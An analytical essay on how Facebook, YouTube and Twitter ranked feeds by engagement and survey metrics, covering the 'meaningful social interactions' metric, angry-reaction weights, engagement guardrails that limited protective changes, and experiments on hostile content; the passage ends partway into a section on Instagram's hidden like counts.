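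Political parties described the same pressure. In an April 2019 report, two Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated that the algorithm had led it to shift from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative. Parties in Spain said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

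These witnesses had interests of their own. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018, and a party that runs a nasty campaign may want to blame Facebook for it. The Polish figure is also one team's estimate of its own behaviour. Facebook's internal research gives the complaints some support. A November 2018 analysis found that links to BuzzFeed and 13 other popular publishers and websites got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative. This shows that a publisher could gain readers by starting arguments, though it doesn't prove that the comments caused the clicks, since controversial subjects may attract both.

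Public data from the period are harder to interpret. Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook's big algorithm change* (2019) reports figures from NewsWhip, a social media tracking company, showing that engagement was 50% higher in early 2019 than in 2018 and that "angry" was the most common reaction to political stories. Nieman Lab points out that the same stories might have risen without help from the algorithm. The most-shared story of 2019 to that point was a 121-word report of a sex offender who might be in Waco, Texas. Its headline included the words "in our area", so people far from Waco probably passed it on as a local warning, and each reshare could count as a meaningful social interaction.

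### When the proxy became a guardrail

A post's score also included a component Facebook called "downstream MSI". This component raised the post in someone's feed if the software predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that you will write a significant comment on a political post. That is worth 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 points. There is also a 2% chance that you will reshare it, and your reshare would lead to ten significant comments from others, worth 300 points. The downstream part adds 0.02 × 300 = 6 points, for a total of 7.5. A friend's holiday photo that nobody would reshare, but on which you have a 20% chance of commenting, scores only 6. The political post appears above it although you are four times as likely to comment on the photo. (These numbers are invented, and they leave out closeness.)

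Company researchers had found that misinformation and "toxicity" were unusually common among reshares. Early tests showed that relying less on downstream MSI for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

The restriction to two subjects left gaps because software had to recognize which posts were civic. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal note, explains that this software missed many posts in countries at risk of violence. It describes a plan to test removing the downstream prediction of shares from all content in most of those countries. A second treatment would slow down posts that were spreading quickly, and a third would demote posts that had already passed through several reshares. For a month, 3% of users would be divided among the three treatments, and another 1% would be the control group.

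Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on false and divisive content, took a proposal for a wider change to Zuckerberg. In an April 2020 memo, she reported that he didn't think the company could "go broad". He was open to a test, she wrote, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

This is a guardrail without a stated margin. At least in the parts of the memo that Hagey and Horwitz quote, Zuckerberg didn't say how large a loss of MSI was "material", so the company could decide that later. Facebook had introduced MSI as a stand-in for wellbeing, but two years later it was using MSI to decide how much to protect its users from false and divisive content.

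The rule would be reasonable if MSI still measured something good for people. But the proposal was meant to remove some of the interactions MSI counted. If fewer people argued over a false story on its fifth reshare, MSI would fall because the change had worked. The staff who planned the experiment also seem to have stopped thinking of MSI as a measure of wellbeing, since their note lists it among "core growth metrics".

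### Four years of changing the weights

An employee had raised the problem of angry reactions before it became serious. When Facebook was preparing to count each emoji reaction as five likes, a staff member warned that this could favour controversial posts. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, report that a colleague answered, "It's possible." They trace the weight of the angry reaction over the next few years:

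| Period | Value of an angry reaction, in likes |
|---|---|
| From 2017 | 5 |
| From 2018 | 4 |
| Earlier in 2020 | 1.5 |
| From September 2020 | 0 |

In 2019, data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. Staff proposed cutting the weights of several reactions that year, but the company rejected the worldwide version at the last minute, partly out of reluctance to rank human emotions. Some employees argued that anger might be essential to protests against corrupt governments. Zuckerberg had once told a user to click the angry face to show dislike of a post, which would have made Facebook show that user more posts like it.

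In 2020 people clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, compared with 11 billion uses of "love" and 63 billion likes. Even at five points each, the angry clicks would have supplied less than 2% of the points from these three sources. But that figure covers all of Facebook and doesn't show where the angry reactions were concentrated. If they are rare on family photos and common on political lies, a small share of all points can still determine which political posts people see.

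When Facebook stopped counting angry reactions, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence but were as active as before. At least for this one weight, the company had been protecting engagement that wasn't at risk. Merrill and Oremus don't give the size of the improvements, and Facebook changed other weights at about the same time. For example, it stopped counting single-character comments, such as a full stop, which had each been worth 15 likes and which people had used to push posts up the feed.

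Facebook also tried to limit the damage by demoting bad posts, often by halving their scores. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that the scores had no upper limit. A typical post scored a few hundred points, but a few reached a billion. After Facebook halved a score of a billion, the post still had more than a million times the typical score and stayed at the top of the feed. A rule barring posts of a certain kind from the top ten places would have kept them out whatever their scores, unlike a penalty in a weighted sum.

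In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave predicted comments and shares less weight for political posts. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of ranking, said that for sensitive subjects the downsides of engagement-based metrics outweighed the benefits. Facebook then showed people much less news of any kind. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* found that reactions to posts by 40 American news organizations fell by 78% over those years, far more than after the 2018 change, while reactions to non-news pages rose. Low-quality sources lost the most. Meta ended the policy in January 2025, and reactions to news rose again, especially to low-quality news.

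Outsiders can't tell what the weights are today. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, an official description updated in June 2026, says several models rank the feed together and that the models and their inputs change frequently.

### Facebook's defence

After the first press reports, Facebook gave its fullest public reply in FOX Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*. A spokesperson said that MSI was meant to encourage conversations between family and friends, and that research shows this contact is better for wellbeing. The spokesperson also denied that a ranking change caused the world's divisions, saying that some had been growing long before Facebook existed.

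Ginsberg and Burke had evidence for the point about friends and family, and Facebook's users found posts from close contacts more meaningful. But MSI also gave points for interactions with strangers, which research on talking to close friends can't justify, and the harm that staff reported came mostly from public posts and reshares.

The leaked documents are also easy to misread because of Facebook's internal "posting culture," according to a former member of the company's integrity staff in Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*. An employee's post may be a considered finding or just one person's opinion. For example, Cameron and colleagues describe a presentation arguing that ranking had encouraged shallow friendships, and other employees disagreed in the comments.

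### What the reshare experiment tested

The best outside test of the causal claims was *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), a study that Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra and Jennifer Pan led with researchers at Meta. For three months during the 2020 United States election, the study removed reshared posts from the feeds of a random group of Facebook users who had agreed to take part.

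NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, in *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), summarizes the results:

| Outcome | Effect of removing reshares |
|---|---|
| Political content in the feed | Down nearly 20% |
| Political news in the feed | Down by more than half |
| Content from untrustworthy sources | Down 30.6%, from an average of 2.6% of the feed |
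| Clicks and reactions | Down |
| Knowledge of the news | Down |
| Political polarization | No significant change |

The experiment supports the claim that reshares brought people more content from untrustworthy sources. It also shows that reshares brought even more news from trustworthy sources, so people without them knew less about current events. The internal memos gave less attention to this drawback of removing reshares. Anyone who wanted to protect users that way would have had to weigh the reduction in untrustworthy content against the loss of knowledge about current events.

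The polarization result is good evidence against a large, quick effect on individual users, but much weaker evidence against small effects. The 95% confidence interval extended about 0.03 standard deviations on either side of the estimate. Hostility between American partisans rose by about 1.1 standard deviations from 1978 to 2020, or 0.026 a year. If reshares had caused a full year's worth of that rise, the experiment could have missed it.

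The study also began in late September 2020, after Facebook had limited downstream MSI for civic posts and stopped counting angry reactions. The control group therefore had a milder feed than people had in 2018. Because the study covered only a small share of users, it couldn't test the most serious complaint, that parties and publishers had changed what they wrote. The outcomes were political, so the results don't show whether anyone's wellbeing changed.

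The chronological-feed experiment from the same project is a closer test of the claim that Facebook became angrier, because it removed MSI along with the rest of the ranking. Uncivil posts in participants' Facebook feeds fell by 43%, from about 3.2% of what people saw, while content from untrustworthy sources rose by 68.8%. So Facebook's ranking in 2020 was showing people more incivility than a chronological feed would have, and much less content from untrustworthy sources. We can't tell from this experiment how much of either effect was due to MSI.

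Facebook was probably right to deny that one ranking change had divided the world, though few of its critics had claimed that much. There is better evidence that its ranking gave people a worse feed and rewarded publishers for starting arguments. The strongest evidence comes from when Facebook stopped counting angry reactions, because the company changed the ranking weight directly.

### A poor proxy, too much pressure, or a mixed motive

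There are three ways to explain what went wrong, and they have different implications for anyone designing a wellbeing measure.

MSI may have been a poor proxy from the start. A long comment can be comforting or cruel, and the formula scored both the same. The team chose the weights in about a month, partly by looking at what led people to post more. If so, MSI scores would have been misleading even if Facebook had recorded them without using them to rank anything.

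Another possibility is that MSI was a tolerable proxy until Facebook began to maximize it. Suppose that 80 of 100 long comments in 2017 were friendly. The company then rewards long comments, publishers learn to provoke them, and a year later there are 120, of which only 60 are friendly. The total has risen by 20%, while the number of friendly comments has fallen by 25%. The Polish party's shift to negative posts fits this explanation, as do the single-character comments. Backstrom said that people will exploit "any optimization" in some ways.

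The last explanation is that Facebook wanted both engagement and wellbeing, and chose engagement when they conflicted. This would account for its quick response to the loss of Android users in India, and for the condition that Zuckerberg set in April 2020. It explains the delay in removing the angry reaction's weight less well. Removing that weight did not reduce activity, so a company that cared only about engagement had nothing to gain by keeping it. Caution, habit and unease about judging emotions seem to have caused at least some of the delay.

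These explanations probably apply to different stages. The poor proxy explains why quarrels outranked kind messages from the first day. The pressure of maximizing explains why the problem spread to people who write for a living. The mixed motive best explains why Facebook took so long to act on what its own staff had found by the end of 2018. Better data could separate the explanations further by showing whether long comments were already a bad sign for wellbeing in 2017, which would mean the proxy was poor to begin with, or became one only after the change, which would mean maximizing them caused the damage.

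### Which of these a floor would have prevented

If Facebook had ranked the feed by something else and required only that MSI not fall, teams would have had no reason to push MSI ever higher, and publishers might have felt less pressure to provoke people. But comments and likes were already declining in 2017, so teams would still have looked for ways to get more comments. A floor under a falling metric works much like a target until the decline stops. If interactions fall by 10% a year on their own, a company has to raise them by about 11% a year to keep them level (1 / 0.9 = 1.11).

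Nor would it have cured the poor proxy, since Facebook could have kept MSI level while friendly comments gave way to hostile ones.

A floor on how people rated their feeds would have had a better chance. Ratings in the summer 2018 surveys would probably have fallen below it within months of launch, while the change was still fairly easy to reverse. The floor would have had to apply to the level of the ratings, not the difference between test groups, because an A/B test would have missed any decline caused by publishers' angrier headlines, which reached both groups. But a bitter election could also push ratings below the floor, and Facebook would then have to work out whether its ranking was to blame. Feed ratings are also only a proxy for wellbeing, though they are harder to raise by provoking arguments.

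The mixed motive would remain whichever metric Facebook chose. In April 2020 it had a proposal to reduce false and divisive content and a condition that MSI must not fall materially. If it had also had a floor on feed quality, there might have been no version of the feed that met both limits, and someone would have had to decide which to relax. For the floor to protect users then, Facebook would have had to give it priority over MSI in advance and leave the decision to people who weren't responsible for engagement.

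## Did ranking by users' own judgments do better?

MSI counted a comment as a sign that a post was worth showing, even if the commenter disliked it. A platform can also ask users directly what they think of a post. In the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe, five of the seven platforms said they already surveyed users about individual posts or videos.

### From a few answers to a whole feed

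Platforms can't ask every user about every post, so they survey a small random sample of users about a few posts. They then train a model to predict the answers from data about the user, the post and how other people have responded. They apply the model to every post they might show, including for users who have never answered a survey.

The predicted answer usually joins the predicted likes and comments in a single score. In simplified form,

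score = predicted engagement + w × predicted answer

Meta, in its official description of how Facebook ranks content, lists predictions from surveys alongside predictions of comments and conversations.

The weight w determines how much the survey affects the ranking. Suppose an angry post has a predicted engagement of 10 and a 30% chance that the reader will call it worthwhile, while a useful post has a predicted engagement of 8 and a 70% chance. If w is 2, the angry post ranks higher, by 10.6 to 9.4. If w is 10, the useful post ranks higher, by 15 to 13. In both cases, the company could truthfully say that it uses people's feedback to rank the feed.

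### Where the errors come from

The largest error is probably in predicting people's answers. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its models' predictions typically have a correlation of about 0.2 with the actual answers. If answers and predictions are roughly normally distributed, the post with the higher prediction in a random pair will get the better answer about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

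Weak predictions are still useful to a platform that has many posts to choose from. If the platform knew exactly how someone would rate 500 posts, the best ten would average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. If it chose ten using predictions that had a correlation of 0.2 with those ratings, they would average about 0.5 standard deviations above the mean. Part of the gap is unavoidable, because people might answer differently on another day. Several platforms also found that the same model worked better for some subjects or users than for others.

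People who answer surveys may differ from those who don't. Suppose half of viewers are satisfied with a video, and 3% of the satisfied viewers answer but only 1% of the others. Then 75% of the answers will be favourable. If the same bias applies to every video, it doesn't change their ranking. But a company with a floor of 70% satisfaction would wrongly conclude that the video had met the floor. In *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021), YouTube says it keeps some survey answers out of the training data to check its predictions. That is a sensible test of the model, but it can't detect this bias because it uses only people who answered.

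The wording also affects the result. Workshop participants got significantly different answers when they asked whether a post made the user angry than when they asked whether it would make people angry. They also found it hard to get anything but a 4 or 5 on five-point scales, and "worth your time" is a low bar. One YouTube survey dealt with this by offering mostly superlative options, from "not good" up to "absolutely outstanding". *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults, had participants divide a limited supply of coins among news sources, so they could not give every source top marks.

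Companies have their own reasons for preferring some survey questions to others. Multiple platforms said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but that the correlation depended on how the question was worded. A company that keeps only the questions that predict retention may end up with another measure of engagement.

Finally, people may answer differently while scrolling than they do a week later. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues moved hostile political posts lower in people's feeds on X. In surveys inside the feed, these people rated their anger about 5 points lower and their sadness about 4 points lower than the control group did, on a 100-point scale. When the researchers asked afterwards about the previous week, they found no significant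 difference. The effect may have been brief, or people may not remember a week of small irritations well. A wellbeing measure would need to distinguish between these explanations.

### "Worth your time" at Facebook

Facebook announced in April 2019 that it was asking people whether posts were worth their time. It began ranking links by the predicted answers in May and added photos and videos in August, according to *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (Sethuraman, Vallmitjana and Levin, 2019). The predictions were based on the type of post, who had posted it and the engagement it had received. Facebook also asked people to list their closest friends, then used patterns in the answers, such as appearing in the same photos, to predict who other users' closest friends were.

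In 2020, the company used the surveys to help rank political posts. In a 15-day test, ranking these posts partly by predicted "worth your time" answers reduced views of misinformation by 12%, according to an internal document that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The survey didn't ask about accuracy, so the reduction was a useful side effect. But the figure doesn't show whether people were happier with their feeds, and 15 days gave publishers little time to adapt.

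The released documents that Cameron and colleagues list include a launch notice titled "Civic Ranking: Engagement-Based Worth Your Time", for a change meant to rank worthwhile political posts higher. Judging by its title, Facebook still relied heavily on engagement to guess which posts people would find worthwhile. Another document describes trade-offs between showing content that people find worth their time and demoting harmful content. Apparently users sometimes valued posts that the company's integrity staff wanted fewer people to see.

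Gupta (2021), in *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking*, announced more surveys on which posts people found inspirational and which subjects they wanted to see less of. She argued that surveys give a fuller picture because people mostly answer them when they are not reacting to a post. She also wrote that engagement would remain one of many ranking signals.

Facebook got better evidence from the small X that lets people hide a post. By 2022 it had used these clicks to predict which posts people would dislike. In a controlled test, ranking with these predictions raised the "worth your time" measure by 3.3% and a measure of useful political discussion by 4.3%. Viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%. These figures come from internal papers, so Facebook didn't select them for publicity. The test also compared what people said about the posts they saw, which the misinformation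 figure did not.

### Clicks, watch time and stars at YouTube

YouTube first found that clicks were a poor measure of what viewers valued. Someone looking for Wimbledon highlights might click on several videos that turned out to show a fan talking in a bedroom, and each click counted in the video's favour. In 2012 YouTube therefore began to use watch time as well. It says that views immediately fell by 20%, and that it accepted the loss because viewers would get more value. Cunningham and colleagues cite a YouTube report that retention later rose.

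YouTube's article illustrates the weakness of watch time with a late night spent on random videos instead of learning a language. The company therefore added satisfaction surveys. Fortune (2019) quotes a spokeswoman who dates the "focus on satisfaction" to 2016, but *YouTube sharpens how it recommends videos despite fears of isolating users* (Arab News, late 2017) says the new feature arrived that January. Arab News also reports that YouTube was surveying nearly 10% of its users. One version asked whether a video from the past week was "one of the best", "one of the worst" or something in between.

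YouTube later described a measure called valued watch time. It asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time they spent watching it only if they gave it four or five. A model predicts the ratings of viewers who weren't asked.

This removes videos that people dislike, but it still rewards long viewing. Three hours of four-star videos count for 180 minutes, while a five-star lesson that solves someone's problem in ten minutes counts for ten. The survey also asks about videos one at a time, so it can miss the regret of someone who liked every video but wishes they hadn't stayed up late watching.

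Satisfaction is also a poor guide to truth. YouTube executives told Arab News that if someone rated a video about a faked moon landing among the best they had seen, the system would recommend it more widely. In a later article, YouTube made the same point about flat-earth videos and explained that human evaluators judge whether such content is misleading or harmful. The evaluators' ratings train software that demotes "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking the rules. YouTube says this cut by 70% the time Americans spent watching borderline videos that it recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. Even if the figure is right, the reduction came from overruling viewers' ratings.

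Outsiders disagree with YouTube about how much the surveys changed. In 2017 Arab News still described maximizing viewing time as the company's chief goal. Mozilla, the foundation behind Firefox, argues that YouTube still puts engagement ahead of people's wellbeing. Search Engine Journal, reporting an interview with YouTube's Beaupré, says that click-through rate and watch time remain important and that YouTube uses surveys alongside them. None of these accounts includes a trial comparing viewers' lives, or even their satisfaction, with and without the surveys.

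### What Twitter users said about their own feeds

An independent study by Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, provides a clearer comparison. The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person. As a baseline, the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed.

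Participants then saw all the tweets in random order. For each one, they said what emotions the author expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also said whether the tweet was hostile to the other side and how it affected their view of each side. The researchers had preregistered their main hypotheses.

| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with newest-first (standard deviations) |
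|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Same, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
| Same, political tweets only | +0.37 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Readers' view of the other side | −0.17 |
| Readers' view of their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Same, political tweets only | −0.18 |

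Twitter's engagement ranking chose tweets that people rated slightly higher overall than the newest ones, and that made them a little happier as well as angrier. Among political tweets, though, it chose angrier ones that people were less likely to want. The newest-first tweets also came from accounts each person had chosen to follow, so the difference can't simply reflect a preference for following angry people.

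Next, in an exploratory analysis, Milli and colleagues scored each tweet 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't. They then built a feed from the ten highest-scoring tweets of the roughly 20 available. Compared with Twitter's own ranking, this feed had less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness, both in the tweets and in readers' reactions. It was also less partisan and hostile.

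But almost all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. A Democrat might reject a Republican's insult but ask for more tweets like a Democrat's insult in reply, so the new feed would remove only the Republican's. The new feed showed about as much hostility toward the other side as the old one, and fewer tweets from that side. The two feeds didn't differ significantly in their effect on readers' views of either side.

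People could give only three answers, so many tweets were tied. The first version broke ties at random. When the researchers broke them in favour of less hostile tweets, people saw much less hostile content, but no more tweets from their own side. So the conflict between what users want and what is good for public debate was smaller than the first version suggested, at least among tweets that people liked equally.

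The experiment has limits that matter for a platform. It used people's actual answers, whereas a platform would have to predict most of them. In the simple model used above, choosing the best ten of 20 tweets by real answers raises the average rating by about 0.8 standard deviations, while choosing ten of 500 by weak predictions raises it by 0.5. Each participant also reported both their preference and their emotional reaction, often within a minute, so a passing mood could make the two agree. Participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally. The experiment didn't test whether people still liked the new feed after using it for a month.

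### Less hostile feeds in longer trials

Later experiments changed feeds while people were using them, but most relied on software rather than users' ratings to judge the posts. Piccardi and colleagues used a language model to find posts with several kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content. Their trial had 1,256 participants and lasted ten days, and feeds used the new ranking for the last seven. People who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the opposing party on a 100-degree scale, and people in a parallel experiment who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder.

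The researchers found no significant effect on engagement, but the experiment was too small to show that a company would lose nothing. People in the group with fewer hostile posts marked 4.15% of posts as favourites, compared with 4.96% in the control group, and reshared 0.46% instead of 0.74%. These falls of 16% and 38% could have been due to chance, but the change would not have passed a non-inferiority test with a 1% margin.

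In a larger, six-month trial, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, assigned 9,386 people to a control group or one of five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X during and after the 2024 American election. Two rankings moved posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning up, and one of these also moved posts with insults and outrage down. Another inserted news from credible sources. The other two replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes or that both parties' supporters would probably value.

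On average, the five new rankings reduced an index of hostility between parties by 0.027 standard deviations. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X. The rankings had no effect on wellbeing, and an index of people's experiences on the platforms worsened by 0.038 standard deviations.

The rankings differed in ways that a company would want to know before choosing one:

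| Ranking | Hostility between parties (standard deviations) | Users' experiences |
|---|---|---|
| Raise constructive posts, lower toxic ones | −0.042 | No significant worsening |
| Add credible news | −0.044 | Worse by 0.068 |
| Challenge stereotypes | No significant change | Worse by 0.064 |

A guardrail on users' experiences would have flagged the news ranking, even though that ranking reduced hostility as much as any other. Stray and colleagues suggest that negative news is unpleasant, and that posts from strangers may have displaced ones people valued. The effects on hostility are small, and with ten main outcomes, one or two could look significant by chance. Piccardi and colleagues found a change in the same direction, which makes the result more believable. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so people still saw the ordinary feed on their phones.

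*Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, a third field experiment, reports that people saw less divisive content, with no loss of enjoyment, when the ranking gave less weight to extreme political users. This experiment also changed the feed according to the researchers' judgment of what was harmful.

Some researchers have gone back to asking users, but with broader questions. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), people answered a survey about their values, and the researchers used each person's answers to set the weights for ranking the tweets in that person's feed. One survey can cover any number of tweets, as long as software can recognize which values each tweet expresses.

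Instagram lets people declare their interests. *CLEAR* (2026) compares short videos recommended because they matched these interests with Instagram's other recommendations to the same kind of user. People liked 11.55% of the matched videos, compared with 9.90% of the others, and the ratio of positive to negative feedback they gave through the content controls was more than twice as high. Yet they skipped more of the matched videos within three seconds and spent less time on them. The comparison wasn't randomized, so the videos may have differed in other ways. Still, the results show why a company's judgment of stated preferences can depend on which metric it protects.

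### A better measure or weaker pressure?

Surveys probably measure what people want to see better than comments do. Facebook's dislike predictions improved users' answers to several survey questions, and Milli and colleagues found that users welcomed political tweets chosen for engagement less than they welcomed newer ones. But no trial has maximized survey answers the way Facebook maximized MSI, for years and across a whole platform, while publishers and political parties adapted.

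Twitter used a model built to find the most engaging tweets and selected ten from a large supply, while the stated-preference feed chose its ten from about 20. Twitter's feed was therefore optimized more strongly for engagement than the other feed was for users' answers, so we can't attribute the whole difference between them to what they were ranked by.

Surveys are somewhat protected against manipulation. A publisher can ask its followers to comment, but it can't easily arrange for them to receive a random survey. The platform can also use new answers to check its predictions. The model that makes those predictions is more vulnerable. Sethuraman and colleagues say Facebook used engagement with a post to predict whether people would find it worthwhile, so a publisher could raise a post's predicted value by provoking comments, at least until enough new answers corrected the model.

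However, collecting new survey answers can't fix a flawed question. If people sincerely approve of insults to the other side or false videos about the moon, optimizing harder for approval will show them more of both. To learn how serious this problem is, a platform could rank by predicted survey answers throughout several regions for a year and measure wellbeing separately. Ranking whole regions this way would give local publishers a reason to respond. If approval kept rising while wellbeing stopped rising or fell, the survey would have failed in the same way as MSI.

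### Surveys as a target and as a floor

Facebook and YouTube have mainly used surveys to raise or lower content in a ranking. According to YouTube's help page, one goal of its system is to "maximize long-term viewer satisfaction". But neither company's account of its surveys mentions a minimum rating that the whole product must keep.

An early Facebook rule came closer to a floor for individual posts. *Using Surveys to Better Understand Viral Stories*, by Tas and Chiraphadhanakul, describes asking people to choose between a viral post and another post. If many people preferred the other post, as often happened with hoaxes, Facebook could move the viral post down. If they preferred the viral post, its ranking stayed the same. So once a post had enough approval to avoid being moved down, its publisher gained nothing from more approval. But the rule only lowered individual posts and set no minimum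 for the feed as a whole.

Two platforms in the workshop used satisfaction surveys to judge launches or long-term progress, which is closer to using them as a guardrail. They found that most ranking changes were too small to affect the survey answers reliably. A Facebook document calls such measures "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

In a 2018 comparison with a holdout, Facebook's MSI change raised the share of people reporting the highest satisfaction by 0.5%, and a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general wellbeing. A guardrail on either measure would not have blocked the change, despite the poor feed ratings that summer. The comparison may have missed the problem because the angrier headlines had also reached the holdout.

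Checking a floor on the overall level would take far fewer answers than detecting a small change from a single launch. If 80% of people call their posts worth their time, 10,000 answers a week measure that share to within about 0.8 percentage points, which is enough to check a floor of 75%. Detecting a fall of 0.1 points from one launch would take about 2.5 million answers in each group. The results would still be biased by who chooses to answer.

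YouTube has one published limit on the level of a metric. It aims to keep the views that borderline videos get from its recommendations below 0.5% of all views. Like a floor, this limit applies to the whole service rather than to each change. But YouTube calls it a goal, and human evaluators rather than viewers decide which videos are borderline.

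## When did limits on lost engagement block changes meant to protect users?

Many companies use engagement as a guardrail metric, so a team that wants to protect users often has to show that its change won't reduce visits or time spent too much. But some protections work by reducing use. If a platform shows people fewer posts that make them furious, some of them will spend less time arguing in the comments, and under an engagement guardrail that lost time counts against the change.

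A non-inferiority test treats a change as damaging until the team behind it shows otherwise. This is sensible for a new kind of advert, but it makes the safety team's job even harder when the change is a protection.

In April 2020, Zuckerberg set a limit on lost engagement by requiring that wider limits on reshares not reduce meaningful social interactions (MSI), a Facebook engagement metric, by much. Later that year, Facebook's staff faced a similar limit and found a version of their change that met it.

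### "Bad for the world"

Facebook asked users whether posts they had seen were good or bad for the world. This differs from asking whether a post was "worth your time", because someone can enjoy a post and still think it makes the world worse. Users were more likely to rate widely seen posts as bad, which alarmed some employees. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, a New York Times article (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020), describes the experiments that followed the survey.

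In a project called "P(Bad for the World)", a Facebook team trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and moved those posts down in people's feeds. In the first experiment, people saw less objectionable content, but they also opened Facebook less often. Facebook calls each opening a session, and its executives watch the number of sessions closely. "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions", the team wrote in its summary.

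In the second experiment, the team demoted a larger set of posts but pushed each one down less. People saw more objectionable posts than in the first experiment, but sessions and time spent did not fall. Facebook approved this version.

The limit on lost sessions therefore weakened the protection without blocking it. Roose and colleagues don't give the size of any of these effects, so it's unclear how large a reduction in bad posts Facebook gave up, or how many sessions it kept by doing so.

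It is also unclear whether the lost sessions were a sign that the product had become worse. Bing's engineers treated return visits as a sign of satisfaction. By that reasoning, the stronger version had made Facebook worse. But in Facebook's experiment with fewer notifications, visits fell at first and recovered within a year. If sessions would have recovered here too, the company rejected a version that was better for users and no worse for the business. Only a longer test could have shown whether they would recover.

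Two months before the article appeared, Facebook published *What The Social Dilemma Gets Wrong* (2020), a reply to a critical documentary. The reply denied that Facebook benefits from misinformation and pointed out that the company demotes posts its fact-checking partners identify as false. The experiments don't directly contradict this, because "bad for the world" covers more than misinformation, but they suggest that at least some posts users considered harmful were bringing people back to the site in the short run.

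### News quality after the 2020 election

In November 2020, false claims about the American presidential election were spreading quickly on Facebook. The company gives news publishers a secret "news ecosystem quality" score, based on signals about their journalism. The score normally has little influence on the feed, but several days after the vote, Zuckerberg agreed to give it more weight. This made mainstream publishers such as CNN and NPR more visible and highly partisan pages such as Breitbart and Occupy Democrats less visible.

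Employees asked whether the "nicer news feed" could stay. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of cleaning up the platform, said the company had never planned to make the changes permanent. John Hegeman, who oversaw the feed, said Facebook might reverse them but would learn from them.

This evidence is weaker than that from the demotion experiments. Roose and colleagues report that the effect on time spent was unclear, so we can't tell whether an engagement limit ended the change. Their newspaper was also one of the publishers that benefited from the change.

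Other proposals seem to have failed for different reasons. One would have notified people who had interacted with false news, and another would have demoted pages whose posts provoke large numbers of hateful comments. Insiders told the newspaper that policy staff restricted both because the effects would fall mostly on right-wing publishers or the people who shared their stories. Rosen disputed this, saying that the first tool hadn't worked as well as hoped and that the second could punish publishers for comments left by hostile outsiders. He denied that reduced use of Facebook had influenced either decision.

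Facebook's spokesman, Joe Osborne, said that no change to the feed was "ever solely made because of its impact on time spent". This can be true of a company with a strict engagement guardrail. Under such a rule, a change needs a good reason to launch and must also avoid a large loss of use, so engagement is never the only consideration, but it can still stop a launch. Osborne also referred to time spent, whereas the team blamed sessions in its summary of the first demotion experiment.

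### Allegations, documents and findings

Much of the later evidence comes from lawsuits over social media's effects on young people. The *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief for several American school districts, drew on testimony and Meta's internal documents, which the districts' lawyers selected to persuade a judge that the case should go to trial. In the *Social Media MDL Public Nuisance Order*, the judge let the claims of one of the districts, in Kentucky, go ahead because there was enough evidence to dispute at a trial. The ruling doesn't establish that the claims are true.

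A separate case brought by state governments went further. In the *Order Denying Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment*, the court refused to end the case early but declined to rule on the particular statements the states considered deceptive. The trial opened in Oakland in August 2026. Meta then agreed to pay $17 billion and add protections for children, settling the claims of 47 states before any verdict, according to AP's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026).

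The settlement is weak evidence of who was right. Meta still refuses to admit wrongdoing, according to Platformer, and had warned that damages could reach $1.4 trillion. At that figure, a company that thought it had only a 2% chance of losing would still save money on average by settling for $17 billion.

CBS News' *Jury finds Facebook liable of deceiving users in Cambridge Analytica case* reports that New Mexico won judgments totalling $942 million in 2026 over Meta's protections for minors, and that the court ordered age checks and time limits. Those findings concern the protections as a whole and don't by themselves establish why Instagram made a particular product decision.

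### Instagram's hidden like counts

The best-documented example is Project Daisy, an Instagram test that hid the like counts on other people's posts but still showed people the counts on their own. Instagram hoped to reduce the stress teenagers felt about likes. The results come from documents Haugen disclosed, and Harvard researchers published those results in *Case Study on Online Youth Harms* (2023).

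| Instagram metric | Change, all users | Change, teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | −1.0% (± 0.9) | Not given |
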